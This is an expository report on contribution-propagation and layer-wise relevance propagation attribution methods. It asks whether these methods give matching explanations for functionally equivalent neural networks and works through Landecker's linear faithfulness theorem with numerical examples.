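# Do contribution-propagation explanations agree across equivalent neural networks?

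## Contributions, networks and functional equivalence

Contribution propagation is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network. It divides the output value among the units that feed directly into the output, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and so on until every input has a share. These input shares form the attribution, which gives the amount of the output that each input accounts for. When the inputs are pixels, researchers usually draw the attribution as a heat map.

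Contribution propagation uses a network's internal units to explain its output, and networks with different internal units can compute the same function. For example, one network might output x₁ directly, while another computes x₁ + x₂ − x₂ using three intermediate units that hold x₁, x₂ and −x₂. The two networks give the same output for every input; at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 9, both output 1. In the first network, a method that divides the output only among the units that increase it, in proportion to their size, gives x₁ all the credit. In the second, the positive units hold 1 and 9, so the same method gives 0.1 to x₁ and 0.9 to x₂, although x₂ has no effect on the output.

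*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies the same construction to an image classifier. The input is a grid of pictures, and each score depends on only one cell. The modified network has an extra layer with two added units. One sums the signals from all the irrelevant cells, the other holds the negative of that sum, and the two cancel in the next layer, so no score changes. Yet one rule from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of propagation methods, now gives nearly all the credit to cells that cannot affect the score.

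Some rules avoid this failure. Landecker (2014) proved in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision* that the basic rule of contribution propagation gives matching attributions for equivalent networks that compute only weighted sums, however many layers they have. How far the agreement extends beyond such networks is less clear and depends on what their units compute.

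### Units, layers and scores

A unit takes in numbers and outputs a single number. A layer is a group of units that take their inputs from the previous layer. The most common kind of unit multiplies each input by a fixed factor, called a weight, and adds up the products, often together with a constant, called the bias. For example, a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights 1 and 2, and a bias of 3 computes x₁ + 2x₂ + 3. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed when someone runs the network or explains its outputs.

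If every unit computes a weighted sum, the network is linear, and adding layers does not expand what it can compute, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum. Practical networks therefore include nonlinear units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. A maximum unit outputs the largest of its inputs. Image networks use maximum units so that they can still detect a pattern when it has moved a little.

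In a two-class classifier, the last unit produces a score whose sign decides the class. Landecker treats the size of the score as the classifier's confidence. An attribution divides up the score because a yes-or-no decision can't be divided.

### The contribution of an input

For some functions the division is obvious. Landecker starts from a definition that Poulin and colleagues gave in 2006 for additive classifiers, whose score has the form

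f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

An additive classifier sums terms that each depend on one input, and the contribution of xᵢ is its term, fᵢ(xᵢ). The functions fᵢ need not be straight lines. Landecker counts as additive both the linear support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary between two classes, and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each input separately.

The obvious alternative to contributions is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the score with respect to each input. Landecker compares the two on the score x₁ + 2x₂. An earlier paper, *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013), makes the same comparison with equal weights.

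| Score | Input | Value | Gradient | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 2x₂ | (5, −2) | 1 | (1, 2) | (5, −4) |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | (−3, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | (−3, 4) |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | (3, −1) | 4 | (2, 2) | (6, −2) |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | (−1, 3) | 4 | (2, 2) | (−2, 6) |

At (5, −2) the score is positive because of x₁, and x₂ lowers it. At (−3, 2) the roles are reversed. The gradient is (1, 2) at both points, so it doesn't show this difference. It does show how to change the score, since raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2 at either point. Landecker instead wanted to measure how much each input, at its actual value, was responsible for the score. In these examples, multiplying each derivative by its input gives the contributions, which at the first point are (1 × 5, 2 × −2) = (5, −4). This attribution, gradient × input, equals the contributions for any weighted sum, but the two can differ for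 nonlinear functions.

The 2013 paper defines the additive score with a bias b at the end, so the contributions sum to the score minus b, because the bias belongs to no input. If the summands are nonlinear, the contributions also depend partly on how the function is written. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals (x₁² + 1) + (x₂² − 1), but reading off the summands gives different contributions. One convention removes this ambiguity by requiring fᵢ(0) = 0 for every i and putting any leftover constant into the bias. Each contribution is then the change in the score when that input goes from zero to its actual value, which makes all zeros the baseline, the reference input against which contributions are measured. Weighted sums meet this convention automatically.

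Most networks are not additive in their inputs. For example, if a maximum unit max(u₁, u₂) were a sum f₁(u₁) + f₂(u₂), raising u₁ from 0 to 1 would add the same amount whatever the value of u₂, but it adds 1 when u₂ is 0 and nothing when u₂ is 1. Even when the last unit is additive, its summands usually belong to intermediate features and not to pixels. Landecker therefore applied the definition one unit at a time and passed the shares backwards. He used additive networks, in which each unit is a sum of functions that each take one input, although the network as a whole need not be additive in its inputs. A ReLU that acts on a single number counts as such a unit because it has only one input.

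### Functional equivalence

Two networks F and G that take the same inputs are functionally equivalent if F(x) = G(x) for every input x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this definition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and define implementation invariance as the requirement that equivalent networks always receive identical attributions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already noted that such networks can have very different internal structures and that LRP does not treat them alike.

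A fair comparison also keeps the explanation method and its settings fixed. For a method that relies on a causal graph of the inputs, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states that only the model may vary, while the graph and its mechanisms stay the same. The baseline must also stay the same. If one network's attribution uses a black image as its baseline and the other's uses a grey one, a difference between the attributions is no evidence about the networks.

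Sundararajan and colleagues give a small example of equivalence that is not obvious at first sight. They start with two functions,

h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) and k = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂),

and build the networks f = ReLU(h) and g = ReLU(k). When x₁ is at least 1, h and k are the same number. When x₁ is below 1, h is negative and k is at most zero, so the outer ReLU turns both into 0. Hence f and g agree everywhere. At the input (3, 1), Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP gives them different attributions, and so does DeepLift, a propagation method that works with changes from a baseline.

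The inner functions h and k are equal wherever x₁ ≥ 1, which is a weaker relation than functional equivalence. At (0, 0) they differ, since h is −1 and k is 0. At (3, 1) they have the same value, 1, and the same gradient, (1, −1), so any method that uses only the value and gradient at the input must give the same result for both. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the input and multiplies by the change in each input. From a baseline of (0, 0), that line starts in the region where h and k differ, and the attributions are (3, −1) for h and (2, −1) for k. This difference is acceptable because h and k are different functions and the method uses gradients from the region where they differ.

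In a region around almost any input, a network of weighted sums and ReLUs computes the same function as a single weighted sum plus a bias. Applying results about linear networks to ReLU networks one region at a time therefore requires accounting for the bias.

Agreement on the data alone is a much weaker condition than functional equivalence. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every collected example. Then 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ give identical outputs on all the data. At (4, 4) both give 8, with contributions (8, 0) for the first and (4, 4) for the second. Both attributions are correct, and the functions are different, since at (4, 0) the first gives 8 and the second gives 4. So matching test outputs do not establish equivalence, and different attributions for two such networks do not count against the method.

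Agreement on data is often only approximate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) took a network that predicts Californian house prices and fitted a linear surrogate, a weighted sum that imitates the network's outputs. The surrogate captured about 65% of the variance in the network's output over the middle 80% of incomes, but about 29% over the lowest tenth, which was excluded from training.

Networks that are equivalent in the strict sense can still differ inside in several ways:

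- Collapsed layers: doubling x and then tripling the result is the same as multiplying x by 6 in one layer.
- Reordered units: two units in a layer can swap places, as long as their weights move with them.
- Rescaled units: 5 × ReLU(x) equals 0.5 × ReLU(10x), because a positive factor passes through a ReLU unchanged.
- Added units that cancel: x₁ equals x₁ + x₂ − x₂.
- Regrouped products: (x₁ × x₂) × x₃ equals x₁ × (x₂ × x₃).

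The list is not complete. It omits the difference between the networks f and g above, which is that a bias is outside a ReLU in one and inside it in the other.

### What "faithful" means

Landecker wanted explanations to be faithful to the network's logic and not introduce their own. In this sense, an attribution is faithful when it agrees with what the network computes, which may mean either the function from inputs to output or the particular steps that produce the output. Landecker's wording suggests the steps, but his theorem compares networks that compute the same function through different steps.

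A faithful explanation can look wrong to a person. Landecker imagines a face detector whose training photographs show faces indoors and everything else outdoors. Such a detector could do well by recognising bookshelves. A heat map highlighting the bookshelves would then be accurate even though it looked absurd, and a sensible-looking map that highlighted the face would be misleading. Similarly, when he applied contribution propagation to a classifier of chairs and dalmatians, part of the contribution for some correctly classified pictures came from the background. One common test measures the share of the attribution that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the network may also use the surroundings. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf. The box test therefore measures, at least in part, how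 plausible an explanation looks to a person.

Surrogate models are called "faithful" in another sense, when their outputs closely match the network's. A surrogate can be faithful in this sense without performing well at the task. On a set of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's surrogate captured 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variance in the true costs. The network captured 87% of the variance in the true costs, and a linear model fitted directly to the data captured 78%.

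Deletion tests measure a third thing, which is how far the score drops when the tester alters the inputs with the largest attributions. The assumption is that a good attribution should produce a large drop. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Deletion and contribution can also disagree when the altered inputs are ordinary. For a weighted sum, setting an input to zero changes the score by exactly that input's contribution, so the two agree. For a maximum unit with inputs 3 and 3, deleting either one changes nothing, but the output is 3, and an attribution that adds up to the output has to assign that 3 to one or both inputs.

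Deletion tests detect some errors. In the network that computes x₁ + x₂ − x₂, deleting x₂ leaves the output at 1, so a credit of 0.9 for x₂ misdescribes the function. But equivalent networks give the same output after every such deletion, so deletion tests can't show whether an attribution fits one network's internal steps better than the other's.

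## How contribution propagation divides an output among the inputs

Landecker's contribution propagation is based on the idea that a unit contributes to the score if it contributes to units that themselves contribute to the score. If a unit U feeds a unit V, then V is a parent of U. The method needs both the contribution of U to the final score, written C(U), and the share of V's value that comes from U, written C(U→V). A unit can have many parents, and it receives part of its contribution through each.

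### The recursion

The method applies to additive networks, in which a unit V with inputs U₁, …, Uₙ computes V = f₁(U₁) + … + fₙ(Uₙ). The last layer has one unit, Y, which holds the score. Three equations define every contribution:

- C(Y) = Y.
- C(Uᵢ→V) = fᵢ(Uᵢ) / V.
- C(U) is the sum of C(U→V) × C(V) over all parents V of U.

The calculation moves back from Y, so it always finds the contributions of a unit's parents before the unit's own. If V is a weighted sum, then fᵢ(Uᵢ) is the weight times the value of Uᵢ, and the second equation gives each input a share proportional to its summand, which is called the ratio rule.

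Landecker derived the equations from three requirements:

- Top-layer summands: a unit that feeds the output directly contributes its summand in the score.
- Equal totals: the contributions in each layer add up to the same number.
- Trustworthiness: the explanation follows the network's own logic.

The summands of Y add up to Y. Because the contributions in every layer have the same total, that total must be Y. The last layer contains only Y, so C(Y) = Y. A unit Z that feeds Y has one parent, so the recursion gives C(Z) = C(Z→Y) × Y. C(Z) must also equal the summand f(Z), so C(Z→Y) = f(Z)/Y.

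That argument determines the shares only for connections into the output. Landecker uses the same formula everywhere else in the network, then checks that it meets the requirements. Other formulas would also keep the totals equal, such as one that splits a hidden unit's contribution equally among its inputs, regardless of their summands. Only the trustworthiness requirement can exclude such a rule, and Landecker made it precise only for linear networks, in the theorem about equivalent networks.

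### A two-layer example

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ + 3x₂, h₂ = x₂, y = h₁ − 2h₂.

Substituting the hidden units gives y = x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₂ = x₁ + x₂. At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 5, h₂ is 1 and y is 3. The ratio rule then gives:

| Connection | Summand | Value of the parent | Share | Contribution passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁→y | 5 | 3 | 5/3 | 5 |
| h₂→y | −2 | 3 | −2/3 | −2 |
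| x₁→h₁ | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| x₂→h₁ | 3 | 5 | 3/5 | 3 |
| x₂→h₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The hidden units h₁ and h₂ contribute 5 and −2. The input x₁ has only h₁ as a parent and gets 2. The input x₂ gets 3 through h₁ and −2 through h₂, so its contribution is 1. A single-layer network that computes x₁ + x₂ would have the summands 2 and 1, so the two explanations match.

Splitting each hidden contribution equally would give x₁ half of 5, or 2.5, and x₂ the other 2.5 minus 2, or 0.5. These contributions also add up to 3, but they differ from those in the single-layer network, so equal totals don't guarantee that explanations agree across equivalent networks.

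A unit collects contribution from each of its parents, so the pattern of connections can show up in a heat map. In one of Landecker's image networks, a unit in one layer could have nine parents while its neighbour had four. He gives this as one reason the pixels of a simple drawn shape received uneven contributions.

### Why every layer has the same total

The first of the proof's two steps is to show that the shares of a unit's inputs always add up to 1. This is true because each share is a summand divided by V, and the summands add up to V.

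The rest is induction, starting from the output, where the total is C(Y) = Y. Suppose that some layer's contributions add up to Y. The contribution of each unit U in the layer before it is the sum of C(U→V) × C(V) over its parents V. To add up the contributions of all these units, we can group the terms by parent. Each parent V's inputs have shares that add up to 1, so the terms for V add up to C(V). Adding these over all parents gives Y again. The same step applies to each earlier layer, back to the inputs.

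The proof does not require the functions fᵢ to be straight lines, so equal totals hold for all additive networks. It does assume that every connection joins neighbouring layers and that no unit has the value zero, because calculating the shares involves dividing by that value.

The denominator of a share can be zero at ordinary inputs. At (3, −1), the example network has h₁ = 3 − 3 = 0, so the shares of x₁ and x₂ in h₁ are 3/0 and −3/0. Treating these undefined shares as zero would give x₁ a contribution of 0 and x₂ a contribution of 2. These would still sum to the output, y = 2, but the single-layer network gives contributions of 3 and −1.

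Landecker calls this a shortcoming of the method's general form and removes it for linear networks. The value of h₁ cancels because it is both the denominator of its inputs' shares and a factor in its own contribution. Each input's contribution is then its value multiplied by the product of the weights along each path to the output, summed over the paths. For x₁, this is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. For x₂, the two paths have weights 3 × 1 and 1 × (−2), so the contribution is −1 × (3 − 2) = −1. Landecker used this cancelled form in his experiments.

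### Shares below zero and above one

A share of 5/3 is odd if shares are meant to be fractions of a whole. Landecker and colleagues did treat them as fractions in the 2013 version of the method. That version used the same recursion and also required the shares of a unit's inputs to add up to 1, but it required each share to lie between 0 and 1, which the 2014 definition does not.

If each share must lie between 0 and 1, the method can't reproduce signed contributions inside the network. Suppose a hidden unit computes 5 − 2 = 3 and has a contribution of 3. Each input must then receive between 0 and 3, but the summands, 5 and −2, are both outside that range.

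The 2013 version allows negative contributions at the top because it uses the classifier's summands directly there, instead of shares. A trivial change to the network can therefore change the contributions. If the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂, with h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 1, then h₁ and h₂ get contributions of 5 and −2. If we add a unit z that copies y and make z the output, the network computes the same function, but y is now a hidden unit, so h₁ and h₂ can each get only a contribution between 0 and 3. Under the 2014 definition, y has a share of 1 in z, so h₁ and h₂ keep their contributions of 5 and −2.

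This problem didn't arise in the network that Landecker and colleagues wanted to explain, because its only weighted sum was the final classifier. Its hidden units were maximum units, which assign all of their contribution to their largest input, and radial basis units, which measure how closely their inputs match a stored pattern. Fractions between 0 and 1 are a reasonable choice for both. The dissertation added a network with weighted sums in its hidden layers, where the signs matter.

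Unrestricted shares can become very large. For example, summands of 100 and −99 add up to 1, so their shares are 100 and −99. The example network has the same shares at h₁ for the input (3, −0.99), where h₁ is 0.03. The large shares do no harm here, because they are multiplied by h₁'s contribution to the output, which is only 0.03, and this gives 3 and −2.97. Other propagation rules limit the shares by adding a small number to the denominator or by counting only positive summands, but these changes also have other effects.

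### The same rule under another name

The ratio rule is better known from layer-wise relevance propagation. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call a unit's contribution its relevance, and the amount that it passes to one of its inputs a message. If unit k has relevance Rₖ, its message to input i is

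Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / (a₁w₁ₖ + a₂w₂ₖ + …),

where aᵢ is the value of input i and wᵢₖ is its weight. The product aᵢwᵢₖ is the summand, so the fraction is the share C(U→V) and Rₖ is C(V). Each unit then adds up the messages it receives from its parents. For weighted sums, this is the same calculation as Landecker's.

Landecker gives one formula, while Bach and colleagues give constraints that any rule in the family must meet. A unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives, and the messages it sends back must add up to the same amount. The ratio rule is one of many that meet these constraints, and Bach and colleagues state that meeting them doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation.

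The counterexample from Bach and colleagues divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of the summands. If the summands are 5 and −2, the output is 3, and the contributions are 3 × 5/7, or about 2.14, and 3 × 2/7, or about 0.86. These add up to 3, but the unit that lowered the score gets a positive contribution. Bach and colleagues say this is unrealistic for many classification problems. The shares 5/7 and 2/7 satisfy both of the 2013 conditions, which suggests that Landecker was right to abandon the restriction to fractions.

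Under the ratio rule, by contrast, a message has the opposite sign to the unit's contribution whenever the input's summand has the opposite sign to the total. If the unit's contribution is negative, such an input can therefore end up with a positive contribution.

In LRP, a unit usually combines a weighted sum with a nonlinear function such as a ReLU, whereas an additive network makes the nonlinear function a separate unit. That unit has only one input, whose share is 1 as long as the function's value is not zero, so the whole contribution passes through unchanged, just as in LRP. Neither version takes a derivative of the nonlinear function, and Bach and colleagues point out that the formula works even if the function has no derivative.

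### Two ways to treat a bias

Landecker's equations have no bias term, and he trained his classifier without one. This did not reduce its accuracy on pictures of chairs and dalmatians, which averaged 94% without a bias and 93% with one. But most trained networks also have biases in their hidden units, and a propagation rule has to specify how to handle them.

Two conventions are common:

- Bias keeps its share: the bias counts in the denominator as if it were one more input. It receives a contribution like any other input and, having no inputs of its own, keeps it.
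- Bias left out: the denominator contains only the inputs' summands. The inputs' shares add up to 1, and the bias receives nothing.

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) put the bias in the denominator and note that biases can then receive some of the relevance. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) pass no relevance to or from biases.

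The choice can greatly change the result. For example, if the unit V = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3 is the output, its contribution equals its value.

| Input | V | Bias keeps its share: x₁, x₂, bias | Bias left out: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | −1, 0, 3 | 2, 0 |
| (2, −1) | 3 | 2, −2, 3 | undefined |

If the bias keeps its share, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ are their summands. The disadvantage is that the input contributions no longer add up to the output. The shortfall is the total kept by the biases, which can be a large part of the score in a deep network. The proof of equal totals still works, but only if each layer's total includes the contributions kept by biases nearer the output.

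Leaving the bias out assigns the entire output to the inputs. At (1, 1), each input's contribution is then twice its summand. The result is worse at (−1, 0), where x₁ lowers V but gets a contribution of 2, because its share is −1/−1 = 1. At (2, −1), the inputs' summands add to zero, so the shares are undefined, although V is 3.

Bach and colleagues also show a rule for a single sum that divides the bias equally among the inputs. At (1, 1) this gives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, which add up to 6. But the contributions depend on how many inputs there are. If we add a third input with weight zero, the function of x₁ and x₂ stays the same, but their contributions fall to 2 and 3, and the new input gets 1 even though it has no effect on the output.

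So the bias convention, like the baseline, has to stay the same when we compare equivalent networks.

### What propagation adds up

Xiong and colleagues use the normalized relevance measure to describe what the recursion computes. The measure is built from walks, which are paths that visit one unit in each layer from an input to the output. A walk's relevance is the product of the shares along it, multiplied by the relevance of the output where it ends. They scale the output relevance so that the relevances of all walks add up to 1. A unit's relevance is then the sum of the relevances of all walks that pass through it.

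The example network has three walks at (2, 1). Multiplying by the output, 3, puts them back on the scale of contributions:

- x₁→h₁→y: 2/5 × 5/3 × 3 = 2.
- x₂→h₁→y: 3/5 × 5/3 × 3 = 3.
- x₂→h₂→y: 1 × (−2/3) × 3 = −2.

Standard LRP adds up the walks that start at each input, which gives 2 for x₁ and 3 − 2 = 1 for x₂. Concept Relevance Propagation, a variant, adds up only the walks that also pass through a chosen hidden unit. For h₁, this gives 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Xiong and colleagues show that any propagation rule with normalised shares and output relevance computes a sum of this kind. The shares are multiplied and added like conditional probabilities, except that the numbers can be negative.

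Propagation computes these sums without listing the walks. One of the test networks, a classifier of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, so about 25.7 million walks lead to each output. The backward pass processes only about 234,000 connections.

The framework requires the summands at each unit to have a positive total, which is a stricter condition than the ratio rule needs. At (2, −1), h₁ is −1 and breaks the condition, but the ratio rule still gives the correct contributions, 2 and −1. The framework also requires a strictly layered network. If a connection skips layers, Xiong and colleagues insert units that copy the value from one layer to the next. These units don't change the output, and under the ratio rule they don't change the attribution either, because each one passes back everything it receives.

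One of their experiments shows why normalised shares matter. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, on sequences of 100 steps in which only one step determined the class. That step received the highest relevance when the shares were normalised to add up to 1. When the shares did not add up to 1, the relevance of the early steps exploded, because those steps are furthest from the output and the error multiplied through the most layers to reach them.

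Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the relevance of a group of walks matches the effect of removing units. For two units, they take the original output, subtract the output without each unit, and add the output without both. In the example network, the output is 3 with both units present, 2 without x₂, −2 without h₁ and 0 without either. The result is 3 − 2 + 2 + 0 = 3, which equals the relevance of the walk from x₂ through h₁. Trained networks are not linear, so the match is looser. In the digit classifier, under the ratio rule, the correlation was 0.95 for pairs of hidden units in different layers and 0.45 when the groups also included an input. Adding the units' separate relevances gave correlations of only 0.46 and 0.01 in the two cases.

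This is good evidence that the relevance of pairs tracks the flow through the hidden layers of that classifier, but it is not evidence about equivalent networks, which may have no common set of hidden units to remove. Xiong and colleagues do not compare the explanations of equivalent networks. Their framework is for identifying what a given propagation rule computes in a given network. The single-layer network x₁ + x₂ would have two walks, with relevances of 2 and 1 on the scale of contributions, whereas the two-layer network has three. The relevances still add up to the same total for each input.

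## The faithfulness theorem for linear networks

Proving that contribution propagation is trustworthy runs into what Landecker calls a serious paradox. To check whether an explanation matches the network's logic, we must already know that logic. But if the network is a black box, we need a trustworthy explanation method to learn that logic.

He gets around this by choosing a network that can be written in two forms. One is simple enough that we know its explanation in advance, and the other has many layers for contributions to propagate through. We can then test contribution propagation by checking whether it produces the known explanation when applied to the layered form.

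Linear networks have both forms, because a linear network of any depth collapses into a single layer, where each input's contribution is its summand.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a linear network whose last layer contains only the output unit Y, and let U₁, …, Uₙ be the units of any earlier layer. Substituting each unit's formula into the next turns Y into a weighted sum of these units:

Y = γ₁U₁ + … + γₙUₙ.

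In this collapsed form, Uᵢ contributes γᵢUᵢ. By Landecker's Theorem 3, applying the ratio rule one layer at a time through the full network gives the same contribution, C(Uᵢ) = γᵢUᵢ.

The proof is by induction, starting next to the output. If Y = w₁Z₁ + … + wₙZₙ, then each Zᵢ has one parent, and

C(Zᵢ) = (wᵢZᵢ / Y) × Y = wᵢZᵢ.

Now suppose the theorem holds for a layer with units V₁, …, Vₘ. This means that Y = α₁V₁ + … + αₘVₘ and that C(Vⱼ) = αⱼVⱼ. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be the units of the layer before it, and let βⱼᵢ be the weight from Uᵢ to Vⱼ, with βⱼᵢ = 0 where there is no connection. Substituting the formula for each Vⱼ into Y and collecting the terms in Uᵢ gives

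γᵢ = α₁β₁ᵢ + … + αₘβₘᵢ.

This is the coefficient in the collapsed form. The remaining step is to check that propagation finds it too. Through its parent Vⱼ, the unit Uᵢ receives

C(Uᵢ→Vⱼ) × C(Vⱼ) = (βⱼᵢUᵢ / Vⱼ) × αⱼVⱼ = αⱼβⱼᵢUᵢ.

The hidden value Vⱼ cancels, just as h₁ did in the two-layer example. Summing over all parents gives (α₁β₁ᵢ + … + αₘβₘᵢ)Uᵢ, which is γᵢUᵢ. Repeating this step for each earlier layer extends the result to the inputs.

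### Matrices and paths

In matrix form, a linear network with three layers of weights computes y = W₃W₂W₁x, where x is the vector of inputs and Wₖ is the matrix of layer k's weights, with one row per unit and one column per input to the layer. Since y is a single number, the product W₃W₂W₁ is a single row, (γ₁, …, γₙ), and the contribution of xᵢ is γᵢxᵢ.

By the definition of matrix multiplication, γᵢ is the sum of W₃[k] × W₂[k, j] × W₁[j, i] over all hidden units j and k. Each term is the product of the weights along one path from xᵢ to the output. Since γᵢ is also the derivative of y with respect to xᵢ, the ratio rule equals gradient × input in a linear network of any depth.

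Setting xᵢ to zero produces a drop in the output that is also γᵢxᵢ, and this drop can be measured without looking inside the network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls it the leave-one-out score and points out that relevance propagation matches these scores exactly in purely linear networks.

### Two networks with the same function

Landecker's theorem compares a network with its own collapsed form, but it also implies that any two equivalent linear networks give the same contributions. Suppose F collapses to γ₁x₁ + … + γₙxₙ and G collapses to δ₁x₁ + … + δₙxₙ. If F and G are equal at every input, they are equal when xᵢ is 1 and all other inputs are 0, so γᵢ = δᵢ. The contributions γᵢxᵢ and δᵢxᵢ are then equal, so the ratio rule satisfies implementation invariance on linear networks.

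For example, let F be the earlier two-layer network, and let G be another network that computes x₁ + x₂:

- Network F: h₁ = x₁ + 3x₂, h₂ = x₂, y = h₁ − 2h₂.
- Network G: k₁ = 2x₁, k₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = k₁ − k₂.

At (2, 1), both networks output 3, and the inputs of F contribute 2 and 1, as before. In G, k₁ is 4 and k₂ is 1, so these units contribute 4 and −1. The input x₁ receives 4 through k₁ and 2/1 × (−1) = −2 through k₂, for a total of 2. The input x₂ receives −1/1 × (−1) = 1 through k₂, so both inputs have the same contributions as in F.

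The hidden units' contributions differ between the two networks. They are 5 and −2 in F but 4 and −1 in G, and only their total, 3, is the same. Theorem 3 applies to hidden units within each network, but it can't be used to match a unit in F with a unit in G, because no two units correspond here. Each unit in G is a mixture of those in F, with k₁ = 2h₁ − 6h₂ and k₂ = h₁ − 4h₂.

The contributions of hidden units can differ even between two networks whose hidden values and outputs always match. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ both copy x₁, and that one network outputs u₁ + u₂ while another outputs 2u₁ + 0u₂. At x₁ = 3, the hidden contributions are (3, 3) in the first network and (6, 0) in the second, but the contribution of x₁ is 6 in both. Input coefficients are unique because the inputs can vary independently, whereas u₁ and u₂ are always equal, so different coefficients on them can give the same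 output.

The same reasoning shows that two linear networks with n inputs are equal everywhere if they agree on n examples, provided none of these examples is a weighted sum of the others. The data in which x₁ always equals x₂ failed to separate 2x₁ from x₁ + x₂ because every example was a multiple of (1, 1).

The converse also holds. If two linear networks have the same input contributions at one input whose entries are all non-zero, dividing the contributions by those entries gives the same coefficients for both networks. The input contributions of a linear network therefore determine its function and contain no further information about its layers.

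### When a hidden unit is zero

The proof divides by Vⱼ, so it doesn't cover inputs where a hidden unit is zero, such as (3, −1) in network F, where h₁ = 0. The output can also be zero, when the input is exactly on the boundary between two classes, and an explanation might be especially useful there. For y = x₁ − x₂ at (2, 2), the shares are 2/0 and −2/0.

The cancelled form still gives an answer, here (2, −2). In an appendix, Landecker writes the entire function of a five-layer network as one nested sum and rearranges it until each pixel's value is multiplied by a sum of products of weights. The network alternates weighted sums with maximum units, but the rearrangement still works because, at a given input, a maximum unit acts like a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on its largest input and 0 on the rest.

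The cancelled form is the right value at these inputs because it is the only one that keeps the explanation continuous. A hidden unit that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a thin slice of the input space, which in two dimensions is a line. Inputs arbitrarily close to that slice have well-defined contributions of γᵢxᵢ, and these approach the value of the cancelled form.

Some hidden units are zero at every input. For example, a unit may compute u₁ − u₂ when both u₁ and u₂ copy x₁. The ratio rule is then undefined everywhere, and the argument from nearby inputs does not apply. The cancelled form gives x₁ two equal and opposite amounts through this unit, so the unit has no effect on the explanation, just as it has none on the output.

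### When units have biases

A network with biases computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so it isn't linear in the sense of the theorem. But if each bias keeps its share, we can treat it as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and copy that input forward to every layer that needs it. The enlarged network is linear, so Theorem 3 applies to it.

If the network computes γ₁x₁ + … + γₙxₙ + c, then xᵢ contributes γᵢxᵢ and the biases together contribute c. Two equivalent networks have the same c, because c is the output when all inputs are zero. They may divide c differently among their individual biases, but this does not affect the inputs' contributions.

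If the bias is left out of the denominator, the agreement disappears. The following example is this report's own calculation, not Landecker's. The function is y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the input is (3, 1), where y = 3. A single layer divides the output in proportion to the input summands, 3 and 1, so x₁ gets 2.25 and x₂ gets 0.75. An equivalent network first computes x₁ − 1 = 2 in a hidden unit, then adds x₂ at the output. The hidden unit gets 2, all of which passes to x₁, and x₂ gets 1.

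| Where the constant is added | Bias left out: x₁, x₂ | Bias keeps its share: x₁, x₂, all biases |
|---|---|---|
| −1 at the output | 2.25, 0.75 | 3, 1, −1 |
| −1 to x₁ | 2, 1 | 3, 1, −1 |
| −1 to x₂ | 3, 0 | 3, 1, −1 |
| −10 to x₁ and +9 to x₂ | −7, 10 | 3, 1, −1 |

The networks in all four rows compute the same function. (In the third row, x₂ − 1 is zero, so the last column uses the cancelled form.) In the last row, adding −a to x₁ and a − 1 to x₂ leaves the function unchanged, but x₁'s contribution becomes 3 − a and x₂'s becomes a. Since a can be any number, the network's designer can give x₁ any contribution.

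Biases must therefore count in the denominator for the theorem to carry over.

### From the theorem to faithfulness

Theorem 3 establishes that two calculations agree. Landecker's conclusion that the method is trustworthy on linear networks needs more than that. The full argument has four premises:

- Summands explain sums: a faithful explanation of γ₁x₁ + … + γₙxₙ credits each xᵢ with γᵢxᵢ.
- Collapsing keeps the function: every linear network computes the same function as some single weighted sum.
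- Equal functions get equal explanations: if a deep network and its collapsed form compute the same function, a faithful explanation of one is a faithful explanation of the other.
- Propagation finds the summands: in a deep linear network, the ratio rule gives each xᵢ a contribution of γᵢxᵢ.

The conclusion follows from these premises. The premises about collapsing and propagation are mathematical facts, but the premise that equal functions should get equal explanations is a standard that someone can reject. Landecker openly presents it as his own mathematical interpretation of "trustworthy". Someone who wants to know the steps of a calculation may reasonably want different explanations for networks that take different steps.

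Landecker avoids circularity by assuming that summands explain sums. He adopts a definition of contribution for additive classifiers and treats the explanation it gives for the single-layer network as the known answer, without establishing it independently. If the definition is wrong, Theorem 3 shows only that propagation reproduces a wrong explanation consistently at every depth.

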